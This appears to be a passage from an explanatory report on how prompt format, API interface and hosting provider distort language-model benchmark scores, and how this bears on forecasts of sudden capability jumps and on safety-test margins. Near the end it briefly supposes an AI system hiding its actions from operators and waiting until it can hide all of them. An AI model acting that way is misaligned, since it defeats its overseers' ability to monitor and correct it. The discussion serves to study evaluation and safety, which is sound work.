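Even with the same prompt and scaffold, the choice of interface for calling the model can change the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface instead of the widely copied Chat Completions interface. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. Both figures come from the companies that offer the interfaces.

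Open models add another complication, because the same model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several providers on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). The typical score was 93.3% at most providers, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which specialises in compressed models. Azure was running old software that ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used the medium setting. After Microsoft fixed it, Azure also scored 93.3%. A researcher who had measured a baseline on Azure before the fix and a new technique elsewhere could have wrongly credited the technique with a 13.3-point gain.

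Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned errors, empty responses or responses that stopped early. Others allowed too few output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 on this test. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after several attempts as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published results. Newer models fared worse than established ones, probably because providers had not yet found all the errors in their set-ups. A test soon after release, when interest in a model is highest, is therefore the most likely to understate its ability.

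### Training models to ignore the format

Developers can also train a model to depend less on format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on different mixtures. The table shows the amount of training data and the percentage of test questions that the model could answer in at least one form and in all four.

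| Training | Data, relative to multiple choice only | At least one form | All four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only, repeated | 1.9 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all four forms | 1.9 | 90.2 | 17.8 |
| Every question in all four forms | 4.0 | 92.2 | 19.6 |

For the 30% mixture shown, the researchers chose the questions on which the untrained model was least consistent. This mixture produced three quarters of the gain in the last column with less than half of the data. Extra multiple-choice training produced none of that gain, so the variety of forms mattered more than the amount of training.

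Some of this gain comes from better answers to hard forms. The untrained model got only 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank questions right, which capped the share it could solve in all four forms. It reached 49% of that limit. After full training, the limit was 32.5% and the model reached 60% of it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate reasoning test, full training added 1.2 points on open questions, 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.1 on true-or-false. GLM4-32B, a larger model from the same family, solved 26.0% of the original test questions in all four forms without this training, more than the smaller model did after it.

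The thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* looks for the cause of prompt sensitivity in training. It covers four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others. Phrasings that worked well for one question often worked badly for another. On average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst phrasing for a question depended on the specific pairing of phrasing and question, and did not show up in the phrasings' average scores.

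During training, each phrasing of a question produces a gradient, a list of changes to make to the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the changes, which cancels about a fifth of their size. The Prompt-TIES method instead discards the smallest changes, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings produce changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 for a parameter, ordinary averaging gives +0.17 and Prompt-TIES gives +0.35.

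On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variance of scores across phrasings of the same question, which lowers the standard deviation by about 30%. Accuracy fell on the small Llama model and rose on the small Qwen model. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where the thesis used LoRA, a technique that needs less computing because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The experiments took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

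A simpler method, mixing all the phrasings in random order, gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models without changing the training algorithm, but it did not reliably reduce the variance. After training, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 34% of the average score on the larger Llama model and 57% on the smaller one.

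## What does this change in the picture of sudden capability gains?

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its highest reported score can rise by tens of points as soon as someone publishes a better way of using it. Some forecasters take these rises as evidence that AI ability can jump with little warning, but the evidence is weaker if part of a rise only corrects an old score that was too low.

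### Jumps without new training

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series on AI forecasting, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls such improvements "unhobbling". He argues that obvious handicaps keep models from using abilities they already have, and that a small change can remove such a handicap. His main example is step-by-step prompting, which he estimates is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation on mathematics and reasoning problems.

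The essay also gives figures for agents. On the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the software problems on its own and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a commercial coding scaffold. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI first released scored 20%, and a version with better post-training, tools and scaffolding scored nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner expects more of these "step-changes" by 2027, on top of the steadier gains from more computation.

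Prompts that improve a model's performance can be discovered long after its release. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, points out that GPT-3 had been in wide use for several months before researchers discovered that it could reason step by step. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and infers that tests before release may not reliably show what a model can do. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed a similar prompt before the chain-of-thought paper, in 2021. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, traces the idea further back, to a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon.

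Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AI progress will be abrupt. Christiano expects a gradual transition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky argues that a small design change can have an enormous effect. Human brains share most of their design with chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt looks like another example, because those five words raised GPT-3's score on one arithmetic test by 61 points.

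Christiano replies in his essay that features of a technology nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly, while features people work hard on tend to improve steadily. Prompting fits this pattern well. In 2020, few people were working on how to word a mathematics question for a language model, so large gains were available to whoever tried. By 2026, after years of this work, the prompts in ReasonLab that asked for written working all scored about the same. On this view, further jumps are most likely in new ways of using models that have had little attention.

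### When the old score was too low

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test at release, and two years later a new technique raises the same model's score to 55%. A researcher then repeats the original test with an ordinary prompt that the model can follow, and the model scores 45%. The technique added only 10 of the 25 points, and the other 15 were available at release.

The correction does not remove those 15 points from the history of AI progress. It moves them to an earlier date, which can make a different step look more abrupt. Suppose that the model's predecessor scored 25% with a prompt that suited it:

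| Event | Published score | Change | Repaired score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 25 | | 25 | |
| New model released | 30 | +5 | 45 | +20 |
| Technique published | 55 | +25 | 55 | +10 |

The published scores show a small gain at release and a large one from a later discovery. With the repaired score, the release accounts for the larger gain. If the format also lowered the predecessor's score, correcting that score would shrink the gain at release. Showing that progress was smooth therefore requires checking every score on the curve, including those that already fit a smooth trend.

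Some apparent capability gains came almost entirely from repairing a poor prompt. Examples include GPT-3's 42-point rise on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and the benefit of ten examples for translation in Reynolds and McDonell's rerun. On MMLU, the choice of a single separator character moved scores by as much as three years of record-setting had. An error that large could hide several years of progress or create the appearance of it.

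Aschenbrenner's agent figures are also open to this objection. A base model is badly suited to tasks written as instructions, so METR's 5% is a doubtful starting point. The score rose eightfold from the base model but only doubled from the released GPT-4. Post-training also changes a model's parameters, so only part of the rise came from using an unchanged model differently. The SWE-bench comparison is between Devin, a complete product, and a model with no scaffold. It shows what a customer gained from Devin, but a simpler scaffold might have recovered some of the same points.

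### Gains measured in training computation

A gain of 10 points on a science test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. They define it in four steps:

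1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same computation, with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The survey's scores come from published papers, not new experiments. Most of its estimates rely on a small model that beat a larger one with the help of the technique. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with worked examples improved on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without them. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so the gain was about 9, the ratio of their sizes. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without any, a gain of more than 26. Most of the techniques in the survey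 had gains above 5. Aschenbrenner cites an Epoch AI survey with a range of 5 to 30, which appears to be this one, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

In a few cases, Davidson and colleagues assumed that each multiplication of the computation adds the same number of points. If multiplying the computation by r adds s points, then a technique that adds g points has

compute-equivalent gain = r^(g/s)

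If doubling the computation adds 5 points, a technique that adds 10 points is worth 2^(10/5), or 4 times the computation. If 6 of those points only make up for a weak baseline, the technique is worth 2^(4/5), or about 1.7 times. Correcting for those 6 points therefore removes more than half of the technique's apparent value.

The error is larger on tests where extra computation helps less. The table shows what a technique that adds 10 points is worth, depending on how many of those points come from baseline repair.

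| Points of repair | If a doubling adds 5 points | If a doubling adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times | 16 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) |

This calculation assumes that the repair would raise the scores of small and large models equally. That assumption often fails, as it did on DROP, where the strongest models lost the most points because of the scoring program.

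One estimate in the survey shows how sensitive the unit can be to the baseline score. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, a scaffold called LATS scored 71 and an earlier one, ReAct, scored 32. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took roughly ten times the computation, added 15 points. The 39-point gain from LATS was therefore equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If ReAct's score had been 10 points too low, the factor would fall to about 86. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because they had only two models from which to estimate the effect of computation.

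They also warn that researchers may choose tests and comparisons that favor their own technique, and that the highest figures may come from tests on which extra computation barely helps. Their formula gave 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting on MATH, and they describe some of these results as implausibly high. The figure of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting is probably also too high, because the largest PaLM had too little training for its size, which made it easier to beat. They found smaller gains with a more recent set of models.

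A format error probably accounts for little of the chain-of-thought figure. On GSM8K, the choice of answer phrase explained only about 2 of GPT-3's 30 points. The figure of 26 for solved examples is more doubtful because it depends on the largest GPT-3's score with no examples, and a poor zero-shot prompt had lowered GPT-3 models' translation scores by many points.

Extra computation at inference can also exaggerate a gain. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a direct answer.

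### Jumps between small and large models

Another kind of sudden gain appears when developers train larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not predict them. Scores typically stay at chance level up to a certain model size and then rise steeply. By contrast, Bowman notes, a model's average skill at predicting text improves so regularly that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's result from small models that together took about 0.1% of the computation. A developer who trains a larger model can expect useful new abilities without knowing which ones, which Bowman compares to "buying a mystery box".

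Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. A model's chance of correct reasoning may rise smoothly while a pass-or-fail score makes the rise look abrupt. Exact matching is a simple case, because every token of the answer has to be right. If a model gets each of ten tokens right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

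| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The left column rises by 10 points from each model to the next. The right column stays close to zero for the first three models and then climbs quickly, so its graph would seem to show a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth curves.

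#### Replies to the metric argument

Several studies found abrupt changes with continuous metrics too. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested versions of models saved during training on MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

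Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability for option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and one that gives the correct option 100% scores 0. All three measures began to improve markedly once the training loss, the error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

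*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that learn addition. It replaced exact matching with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves. Models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters, so the pass-or-fail metric alone did not create the clusters.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a smoother metric may measure the wrong thing, such as how closely an answer resembles the reference rather than whether it is right. It also lists tasks that it says still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The survey criticises one rule for detecting emergence that amounts to dividing the total rise in scores by the median step between models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and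 the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence under the rule, even though the last step is 70 points.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* accepts that pass-or-fail scores can mislead, so it uses continuous measures such as the spread of the model's word choices and the length of its words. Several of these changed abruptly at the same time, which is good evidence of a sudden reorganisation in small models. However, these measures do not show whether a large model suddenly becomes able to do a task.

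#### Format as another cause

Prompt format could produce an apparent jump that a continuous metric would not remove. GPT-NeoX-20B did no better than chance on ARC-Easy when the options had letters, although it had learned most of the answers. On a graph of the lettered scores, the model would appear to lack this knowledge and better models would appear to acquire it suddenly. The probability of the correct letter would also be near chance, so measuring it instead of accuracy would not reveal the mistake. MMLU questions usually have lettered options, so the threshold in Du and colleagues' results could partly mark the point at which a model learns to connect letters with options. Repeating the test without letters would help to separate this from the growth of knowledge.

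*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied example order), who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and linguistic knowledge. If they are right, a sudden rise on a few-shot test may partly reflect the model getting better at using the examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting is itself an example of emergence, since Wei and colleagues found that it raised scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters. They also found that enlarging PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the errors in which it had left out one step or misunderstood the question. If a solution needs five steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will get about 8% of its solutions right, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will get about 59% right. Steady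 improvement on single steps could therefore explain some of the sudden rise in correct answers, although we can't tell how much from their results.

### Gains that remain sudden

Some very large jumps remain after the baselines are corrected. Step-by-step prompting, for example, kept almost all of its gains on MultiArith and GSM8K, with no change to the model's parameters.

Progress on competition mathematics also surprised forecasters, for reasons that go well beyond format. According to Aschenbrenner, the best score on MATH rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by the middle of 2022. Bowman describes a competition in the summer of 2021 in which forecasters with cash incentives and access to experts predicted scores on two tests. A year later, the results already exceeded the consensus forecast for 2024. Google's Minerva reached the 50% on MATH after further training on a large set of scientific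 papers, and it used voting over many solutions. Davidson and colleagues note that the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH. Fixing PaLM's prompt might narrow that gap, but the extra training gave Minerva new material to learn from.

Fixing a poor prompt format late also produces a sudden gain for anyone who had been using it, such as someone who translated French with OpenAI's published zero-shot prompt. The abrupt change was in what people knew about the model, and it is weak evidence of how quickly the ability had developed during training.

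All-or-nothing metrics can be the right ones for a user. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. Yudkowsky argues more generally that even if a technology improves continuously by some measure, "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". For example, an AI system that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them. A smooth metric would help an evaluator see such a threshold coming, but crossing it would be just as important.

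### What a repaired baseline means for safety tests

Suppose a developer has promised to restrict a model once it scores 50% on a set of dangerous tasks. Later techniques may raise the score, so the developer applies the restrictions at 35% to leave a margin of 15 points. The model from the earlier example scores 30% with the badly formatted prompt, and the developer releases it without restrictions. With an ordinary prompt, it would have scored 45% and triggered the restrictions. Two years later, the new technique takes the model to 55%. The 15-point margin would have covered the technique's real gain of 10 points, but the format error had already used it up.

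Davidson and colleagues recommend margins of this kind. They argue that evaluators should use the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower limit, since later techniques may raise it. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

An inflated gain can also make a margin too wide. An evaluator who reads about the 25-point jump might add a 25-point margin to a test that already uses a good prompt, and so restrict every model that scores 25% or more. A model that scores 30% with that prompt would probably reach only about 40% with the technique, well below the limit. Evaluators should therefore base the margin on gains over baselines as good as their own.

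The European Union's code of practice and the NAAIMES guidance both treat underestimating a model's capabilities as a problem that evaluators have to control. This is difficult before release, when many safety tests take place and evaluators have had little time to learn which formats suit the model. In its tests of hosting providers, Epoch AI similarly found that set-up errors were most common just after release.

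Improvements that take little computation are also a problem for rules that apply only to large training runs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for a new technique typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, so many more people can improve a model than can train one. Fixing a prompt's format usually requires no fine-tuning or research. If a model scores low on a safety test because of a bad prompt, any user may find a better prompt by accident.
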